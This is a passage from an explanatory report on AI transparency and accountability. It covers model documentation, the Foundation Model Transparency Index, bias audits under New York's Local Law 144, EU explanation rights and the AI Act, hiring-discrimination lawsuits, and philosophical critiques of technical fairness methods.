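Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards matter to users. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29 percent for the 16 models in one batch, with no significant change in a comparison group. For the 26 models in the other batch, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, almost the same as in the comparison group. The evidence that cards attract users is mixed, and downloads don't measure whether users avoided applying models to unsuitable tasks.

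*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found 62 free tools for detecting or reducing bias, of which only about 20 (32 percent) had been updated in the previous year. Half offered both detection and correction. An agency that depends on an abandoned tool takes a risk, but a tool that only calculates error rates may need no updates. The count does not show who uses the tools.

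### Are AI companies becoming less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build large general-purpose AI models. It lists 100 kinds of information about how a company built and tested its main model and how people use it, and the company earns one point for each kind it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell sharply after rising the year before.

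| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| **Highest score** | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| **Companies scored** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| **Companies that filed their own reports** | 0 | 14 | 7 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. If they overlap, a model may do well on a test because it has seen the answers.

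The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several others stricter. Fewer companies filed reports, so the team had to search for information on the six that did not. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. After companies saw their provisional results and supplied clarifications and corrections, the average rose by almost 10 points, about a quarter of the final figure. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

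*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24 indicators to every model. All of them concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 41 releases examined met an average of 8.9 indicators. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. The newer releases lost 38 indicators and gained 28, a net loss of less than half an indicator per release, which is a much smaller decline than the index's average suggests.

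A total score can stay the same while the information disclosed changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two releases from a family of unusually open models, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 added information on three indicators, including the hardware used, and dropped it on three others, including the amount of computing used in the final training run. Islam and Zaman covered only models whose weights anyone can download, so their results do not extend to closed models.

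A low score in either study means that a company did not publish enough, though it may have done careful work in private, and a high score does not show that the work was good. Two members of the index's team scored each item independently and agreed 89 percent of the time, so the scoring is fairly consistent, but this does not show whether a company's statements are true. On some items, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. A city buying a model to screen benefit claims could use the index to help decide which vendor to question, but not to learn how any vendor's model treats applicants.

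### What practitioners say about their work

Interviews can reveal what published documents leave out, including problems that a company would rather not record. In 2019, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, based on interviews with 35 practitioners at technology companies and a survey of 267. They found that practitioners' concerns often differed from those in the research literature. Researchers mostly proposed changes to algorithms, while product teams tended to look first at their data and wanted help deciding what to collect. Many teams lacked information about people's race or sex, which most fairness measures require.

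Experiments on bias correction compare methods on a fixed dataset. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it makes the experiments less useful to product teams, who can often collect better data.

Later interviews concentrated on the people whose job is to raise ethical problems. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues spoke to 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, published in 2021. The practitioners described companies that mostly reacted to problems after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and that seldom rewarded staff for preventing them. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues described three obstacles in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, which draws on interviews with technology workers responsible for ethics:

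- Companies organise their work around product launches, so an objection that delays one is unwelcome.
- Managers set goals that they can measure, and it is hard to put a number on a harm that did not happen.
- Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships that ethics staff need in order to influence product teams.

As a result, workers who raised concerns did so at personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

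These obstacles explain how a company could have ethical principles, trained staff and completed forms, and still launch a harmful product. But such interviews cannot establish how common the obstacles are, because the participants were volunteers, not a random sample of the industry. The interviews also give mainly one side of each disagreement. A manager who overruled an ethics team might say that its objection was weak, and only the records of particular decisions could show who was right. Separate groups of interviewees agree, which makes the general picture more credible, but they may agree partly because complaints spread within a profession.

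Of the 13 leading developers that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the teams that build and release their main model. At the other ten, the public cannot see where ethics staff fit in the organisation or whom they report to.

Kroll's remedy is an ethics board with the power to approve or refuse, separately, collecting data, using them to investigate a sensitive question and using the answer. A retailer's board might decide whether to keep customers' purchase histories, whether to predict pregnancy from them and whether to send advertisements based on the prediction. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, could only advise. A board of the company's own staff would still face the conflict of interest that Raji and colleagues describe, and Kroll recommends consulting outside experts and customers.

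### Does teaching ethics change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, publishes a code of ethics for its members. Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested the code's influence in a 2018 paper, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision at work. They instructed only some participants to consider the code. The instruction had no observed effect on participants' answers.

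The experiment is good evidence that giving people a code of ethics does not have a large effect, but it cannot rule out a modest one. If the 168 participants were divided equally and half of each group would normally choose the more ethical option, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 15 percentage points on any one scenario. The participants also read the code on their own, with nothing at stake. A code might have an effect when an engineer can cite it to a manager in a real dispute, or when someone could lose their job for breaking it, but the experiment did not test either situation.

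A course can teach skills as well as principles. Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019), in *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, describe one that New York University first offered in spring 2019. They designed it because technical students often regard ethics courses based only on texts as a distraction. Their students repeated part of ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, used LIME to explain predictions and tried out software for correcting bias. For the final project, pairs of students examined an existing automated decision system. They measured its accuracy for different groups, chose and justified a fairness measure, and said whether they would be comfortable seeing the system in public use.

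One approach to ethics training teaches technical methods and ethical judgement together, and a comment from one student shows why that makes sense. The student had long tried to persuade colleagues that choosing between the mean and the median to set an insurance rate was an ethical decision. Suppose four customers claim £100 each and a fifth claims £1,100. The median claim is £100 and the mean is £300. Charging everyone the mean covers the insurer's costs but makes four customers pay three times what they claimed. Charging the median leaves the insurer £1,000 short. Calculating both figures doesn't settle who should bear the cost of the large claim, so somebody has to decide.

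Students praised the course, and several asked for more on transparency. Their teachers judged all the teams' projects insightful. These results show that the course interested students and that they could do the analysis when graded on it. The evaluation had no comparison group and did not follow students into their jobs, so it does not show whether they later made different decisions.

Even a course that greatly improved students' judgement would not remove the obstacles that ethics staff describe. A graduate who can calculate error rates by group may spot a fault that colleagues have missed, but acting on it may require delaying a launch, which junior employees seldom have the authority to do. Amsterdam's project stopped because an alderman had both the results by group and the authority to end it.

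## What happened when laws required audits and explanations

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias voluntarily, but since July 2023 New York City has required employers to have some hiring software tested every year. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The New York law, Local Law 144, has been studied more thoroughly. Few employers have published audits, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law.

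### What New York employers must publish

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must compare the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

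That median can hide differences in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

An employer doesn't have to act on a low ratio, according to city guidance described in JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, so an employer cannot easily estimate the fines for ignoring it.

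### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

Other laws do prohibit discriminatory results. *Disparate impact*, which European law calls indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones.

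An American court first asks whether the practice causes a substantial disparity. If it does, the court asks whether the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it is, the court asks whether another practice could meet the same need with less discriminatory effect. New York State's test also covers necessity and less discriminatory alternatives.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first question. Federal agencies said in 1978 guidelines that they would generally regard a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Galdón-Clavell follows Watkins and Chen (2024) in treating 0.8 as a benchmark and not a legal determination. These invented results show why 0.8 is only a benchmark.

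| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | What the ratio hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small employer** | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | The difference could easily be chance |
| **Large employer** | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | The difference is far too large to be chance |
| **Lenient filter** | 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Group B is rejected five times as often |

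The small employer fails the four-fifths rule on very weak evidence, while the other two pass despite large disparities. The ratio also doesn't help answer the second and third questions. A fire service might lawfully use a lifting test with a ratio of 0.5 if the job requires that strength and no fairer test would do. A personality quiz with a ratio of 0.75 would be much harder to defend if it didn't predict job performance.

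### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audit reports for 18 of the 391 employers and notices for 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found audit reports for 14 and notices for 12.

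These numbers seem to imply that most employers ignored the law, but many may not have been covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

An employer that gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 30 percent and a CV review 30 percent needs an audit. An employer that uses the same tool but gives the score and the interview 40 percent each and the CV 20 percent doesn't need one, as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule other conclusions. Someone who applies to both would be assessed with the same software but protected at only one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

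Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why they might not have found an audit or a notice. The employer might:

- use no such tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is not covered
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but be withholding it
- send notices to applicants privately
- have published the documents somewhere hard to find

Some of the missing audits would be breaches and others would not. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, including the 18 with published audits, 90 percent of covered employers had published one. If it covered 200, the figure would be 9 percent. Galdón-Clavell cites the study as finding that 5 percent of "covered employers" had posted audits, but nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covered.

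The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. This helped applicants if the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer, but the law does not require anyone to test recruiters.

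### What the published audits reveal

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and colleagues mostly at universities later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. These results can be consistent because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits. An audit with 20 ratios needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53 percent. Small groups will also produce some low ratios by chance. All the low ratios in the 116 audits came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

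Employers may also be publishing mainly their better results. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed an audit containing ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because rejected applicants could use them in lawsuits.

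Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. Of the 116 audits, 83 percent reported that the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applied + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

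Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 0.30, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women it advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27.

On this assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is unlikely. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent, which is still high for documents that employers present as evidence of fairness.

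Some audits contained almost no information about real hiring. The law allows test data when there are too few real records, and 16 percent of the audit reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which almost guarantees a good result because random scores favour no group on average. Employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, even if little of that data is their own. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to include results from the same analyses.

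Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two careful auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool.

### How the city enforced the law

New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

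The department relied mainly on complaints, but few people complained. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also have to know that a covered tool rejected them before they can complain, and many would have no way to find out.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That is a weak defence when most test complaints never reached the department. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations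 without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The city has since become more assertive. Samuel Levine, who became the department's commissioner in early 2026, has more money and staff and a new research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. But law firms have a commercial interest in predicting tougher enforcement, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025.

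### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows companies and public bodies to make purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only in limited circumstances. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

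The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough.

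The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A LIME explanation seems a riskier way to comply, because it only approximates what the company's model did.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. TalentClue, which withheld its ranking rules from Barcelona's employment agency, could not rely on secrecy alone if one of its scores fell under the rule.

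The main gap in the European rule resembles the one in New York. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In Amsterdam, staff made the final decision, so the city could argue that the article did not apply. The court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But an applicant still has to find out how much weight the lender gave the score.

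A court judgment establishes what companies owe people, but researchers would still need to measure what people receive. They could copy the New York study and have volunteers request explanations from several hundred lenders, then count how many volunteers received one and check whether changing the stated facts changed the result.

### The AI Act's duties and their postponement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must:

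- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- examine training data for possible biases
- write technical documentation and build in automatic record-keeping
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- assess whether it meets the requirements before selling it, and monitor it afterwards

Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and inform the people affected. Public bodies must also assess how the systems affect fundamental rights. For large companies, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. New York can charge at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation.

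The Act requires developers to look for bias, but it has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so they must decide how to measure bias and how much is acceptable. Developers of hiring systems also carry out the pre-sale assessment themselves. But they have less freedom than a New York employer to decide that the law does not apply. A developer that concludes a system in a listed area is not high-risk must document its reasons, and it cannot reach that conclusion if the system profiles people, as software that ranks job applicants normally does.

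The Act also partly fills the gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. People seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made the final choice.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Galdón-Clavell, citing the European Commission, reports that amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. These duties therefore have no compliance record yet, and New York's experience is one of the few guides to what may happen.

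### Suing the vendor or the employer

People who suspect discrimination can also sue, and they may be able to force a company to hand over evidence. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023 against a company whose software screens job applicants for employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers. In 2025 she allowed people over 40 to pursue the age discrimination claim together.

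Lin ruled on further claims on 22 June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover applicants outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software rejects people using proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

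The ruling decided which claims could proceed, not whether Workday had discriminated. Workday denies the allegations and says its software considers only qualifications. Even if that is true, an employment gap could count as information about qualifications and still be a proxy for illness.

A second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests a different legal argument. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, the question is whether an AI score of a job applicant is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If it is, applicants could gain rights to see the report and dispute mistakes in it without proving discrimination.

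The main difficulty in the lawsuit over layoffs at Meta is proof. The employees allege that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to dismiss, and that it targeted people who had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July 2026 Judge William Orrick declined to block the dismissals of 26 people. He said the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026).

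The Meta employees had also signed agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration, as most American workers have. They therefore cannot bring a class action or put their case to a jury, and any evidence one of them uncovers may stay confidential. Local Law 144 would not have helped them, because its audits cover hiring and promotion but not layoffs, and compare people by race and sex but not by disability or leave.

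### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so much of the pressure on employers was supposed to come from the risk of other legal action, including by the EEOC. Since 2025 the federal government has largely withdrawn that threat. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritizing the enforcement of disparate impact rules. The EEOC then decided to close, by the end of September, pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Mills reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further, arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

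The administration argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race to equalise their results. The four-fifths rule can have that effect if an employer treats 0.8 as a target. The objection applies less to the legal test, because the test permits a disparity if a necessary, job-related practice causes it and no fairer alternative would work.

Workers can still sue for disparate impact because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and an order or memo cannot repeal a statute. States also have their own laws. Illinois, for example, prohibits employers from using AI that has discriminatory effects and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups (discussed from a business perspective in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

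Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It originally required developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it until 30 June 2026.

### Should the law require technical tests?

The best argument for requiring tests is that they produce evidence people cannot gather themselves. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot compare it with the thousands that an audit can cover. Even New York's weak law led to the publication of ratios below 0.8 that outsiders would probably never have seen otherwise.

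Employers can reasonably complain that publishing an unfavourable audit gives evidence to people who might sue them, while a company that decides the law does not cover it reveals nothing. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered legal protection to employers that publish in good faith. Such protection would probably lead to more audits, but it could also shield discrimination if it covered the hiring practice as well as publication.

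Critics also doubt that the required test measures the right thing. Galdón-Clavell objects that it covers only the tool, not the rest of the hiring process, where recruiters may undo or worsen the tool's effect. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the choice of metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. These are arguments for a better test, and Gerchick and colleagues, who consider the present audits inadequate, propose a public register, a standard format, the preservation of old audits and comparisons for more groups.

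A register would make audits easier to find, but a missing entry would still be ambiguous. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no covered tool. An employer that filed neither would be in breach, and the department could check a random sample of the statements without waiting for complaints.

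## The philosophical argument over what technical methods leave out

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm. Nissenbaum counted people as accountable if they step forward to answer for harm they have caused through some fault of their own, and described four barriers to this. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, find all four barriers in machine learning.

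The problem of *many hands* arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose mistake caused the harm. For example, a lender may adapt a model that one company trained on another company's data, and a bias could have entered at any stage.

Software companies also treat *bugs* as natural hazards for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse easier to believe, because even a good model makes mistakes. Suppose a system for detecting skin cancer is 94 percent accurate in tests. If it misses someone's tumour, the developers can say they expected errors in 6 percent of cases, even though they chose to release a system with that error rate.

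Using *the computer as a scapegoat* shifts blame from people to a machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Mathematics can be a scapegoat too. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe of using it as one when the company attributed the racial gap in COMPAS's errors to the conflict between fairness criteria. That conflict accounts for only part of the gap.

*Ownership without liability* means that companies claim strong property rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. A vendor might cite trade secrets to keep auditors out and use its terms of service to avoid paying for damage the software causes.

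Cooper and colleagues combine these ideas with a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee. The forum can question and judge them, and may be able to punish them. Amsterdam's alderman answered to the city council in this way. Local Law 144 requires a New York employer that uses audited software to reject an applicant to publish some ratios, but not to explain the rejection to the applicant. Error rates help a forum ask better questions, but only if the forum already exists.

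Technical work can still weaken the barriers to accountability. Researchers could have dismissed unequal error rates as bugs, or as inherent to statistics, but many of them insisted that developers fix them. Where nobody can work out which of the many people involved caused a harm, Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability, which makes whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pay for it even without proof of fault. However, compensation alone does not hold anyone accountable. Australia's government compensated Robodebt's victims, but the payments did not establish which officials were to blame.

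### The argument in five steps

Nissenbaum's barriers concern accountability. The wider argument covers fairness, transparency and interpretability as well, and has five steps:

1. A technical method works on a simplified version of a decision, with a fixed goal, label, set of groups and set of possible actions.
2. Whether the decision is just also depends on matters outside that version, such as why the groups differ and what happens to people afterwards.
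3. Better methods could not bring all of those matters inside.
4. So technical methods are not sufficient.
5. People who use data are responsible for the rest.

Almost everyone accepts the first step of this argument, since any method has to simplify something. Most of the disagreement is about the third step. If that step is false, the present gaps are just unfinished technical work. Many people who accept the argument add that the methods are still necessary, but that claim needs its own defence.

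### Five ways to simplify too much

Computer science students learn abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit leads designers into five traps.

| Trap | What designers overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | The people who act on the output | A score comes with a fairness guarantee, but judges follow its recommendations only some of the time |
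| **Portability** | Differences between places | Generators designed in France failed in West Africa, because the engineers had not considered how villages would share them and pay for power |
| **Formalism** | Meanings of fairness that a formula cannot capture | Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical |
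| **Ripple effect** | How a tool changes the institution around it | Risk scores may lead courts to value locking up dangerous people over rehabilitating them |
| **Solutionism** | The option of building nothing | A court orders a score that predicts missed hearings without asking whether people miss them because they are poor |

To illustrate the framing trap, suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow 27 of the 30 recommendations in group A and 18 of the 30 in group B, the court detains more people from group A even though the tool treats the groups equally.

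*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes research that found something similar in Kentucky. Risk scores there benefited white defendants more than Black ones, although the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

This evidence supports the second step of the argument but also counts against the third, because researchers found the problem by measuring it. Researchers also measured how judges respond to a score in the trials in Wisconsin and Utah courts. They can study portability and ripple effects too, at least in part. Selbst and colleagues themselves recommend that designers include at least one social element, such as an institution, in their models.

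Some technical researchers are already widening their models. Ferrara studies people as members of networks. For example, a navigation app that speeds up traffic overall might take passing customers away from one neighbourhood's shops. Ferrara also describes a test of how a model reaches its decisions, in which a second model predicts people's groups from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it selects them at equal rates.

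The formalism and solutionism traps are harder to escape by measuring more. Fairness is a contested idea, and Selbst and colleagues argue that communities should be able to change its meaning through debate and law. Programmers can update a formula when the meaning changes, but somebody still needs the authority to decide what the new formula should be and whether the system should be built.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes results, while the other articles emphasised history, inequality and power. The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because the search for humanities articles deliberately included critiques of engineers' approaches. Nineteen of the engineering reviews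 also defined fairness by how people or systems make decisions, so engineers had not ignored procedure.

### Fair decisions in an unequal society

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) gives a better reason to accept the second step. *Formal* fairness depends on whether a decision treats people consistently, given their characteristics at the time. *Substantive* fairness depends on whether the decision reduces or deepens social hierarchies, such as the subordination of one racial group to another.

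Green's main example is a perfect risk score. Suppose the score correctly identified everyone who would reoffend, 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, and a court detained all 70. The court would make no mistakes, so the error rates would match across groups and the score would be calibrated within each. But if group A's higher rate results from past discrimination, detention adds to the harm its members have already suffered.

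The court in the example fails at least one formal criterion, because it detains the two groups at different rates. But equalising those rates would mean releasing some people who will reoffend or detaining some who won't, and neither would undo the discrimination. No choice among the criteria therefore addresses the injustice Green has in mind.

Green proposes reforms before and after the decision. American colleges, for example, argue over whether to judge all applicants by the same standard or make allowances for disadvantage. A reform before the decision would distribute school resources more equally, so fewer applicants would be disadvantaged. A reform after it would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so rejection would matter less.

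Green calls this an escape from the impossibility theorems, and in a sense it is, because the conflict disappears when base rates are equal and matters less when the stakes are low. But school reform may take a generation. Judges need a standard for the decisions they make in the meantime, and the theorems still apply to those decisions.

Green also argues that risk scores make preventive detention look legitimate and so block better alternatives. That may be true, but Narayanan points out that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent larger ones.

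### The case against predicting what individuals will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about the person based on that prediction. This class includes COMPAS but not software that grades essays by imitating examiners, because such software doesn't predict a future event.

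To show what can go wrong, they imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so some families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Parents can no longer plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who pass drive less carefully because a model has rated them safe, and those who fail cannot find out why.

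An age limit is also a crude prediction, but everyone knows the rule in advance and can plan around it. A comparison of accuracy would leave out that benefit.

Wang and colleagues make seven objections to such systems. Several appeared in earlier examples, including labels that differ from what matters and disparities that no correction removes. The most basic objection is that predicting an outcome does not show whether an action would change it, which the researchers in the Utah trial also raised about bail. Tutoring might stop a student with bad grades from leaving college, but not one who is moving to another city.

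Past decisions can also distort the data. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals had often sent them to intensive care. If a hospital treated them as low-risk patients, it would take away the care that had protected them.

Accuracy may also fall when a model is used in a new place. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The company reported that the tool scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. A 2021 study found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

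These objections show that prediction often disappoints, but many of them also apply to people. A caseworker who decides whom to investigate is predicting too, using the same flawed records. The evidence, like the published case histories, may also overrepresent failures. Wang and colleagues found some of their 47 systems through news reports about algorithms, then examined in detail eight that they chose for their importance and reach.

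Wang and colleagues propose that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, so that civil society groups do not have to prove harm afterwards. This is reasonable, as long as developers can meet the burden by showing that the system does better than the realistic alternative. A randomised trial like Utah's would be good evidence. In their 2023 draft, they called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the version published in 2024, they instead conclude that the systems "fail on [their] own terms", which is easier to test because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

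Some of the objections also point towards better technical work. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) want researchers to move from prediction problems to intervention problems, in which the goal is to estimate what an action would change. For example, a college would estimate how much tutoring would help each student, but it would still have to decide whether to spend its money on tutoring, grants or something else.

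### Who benefits from governance tools

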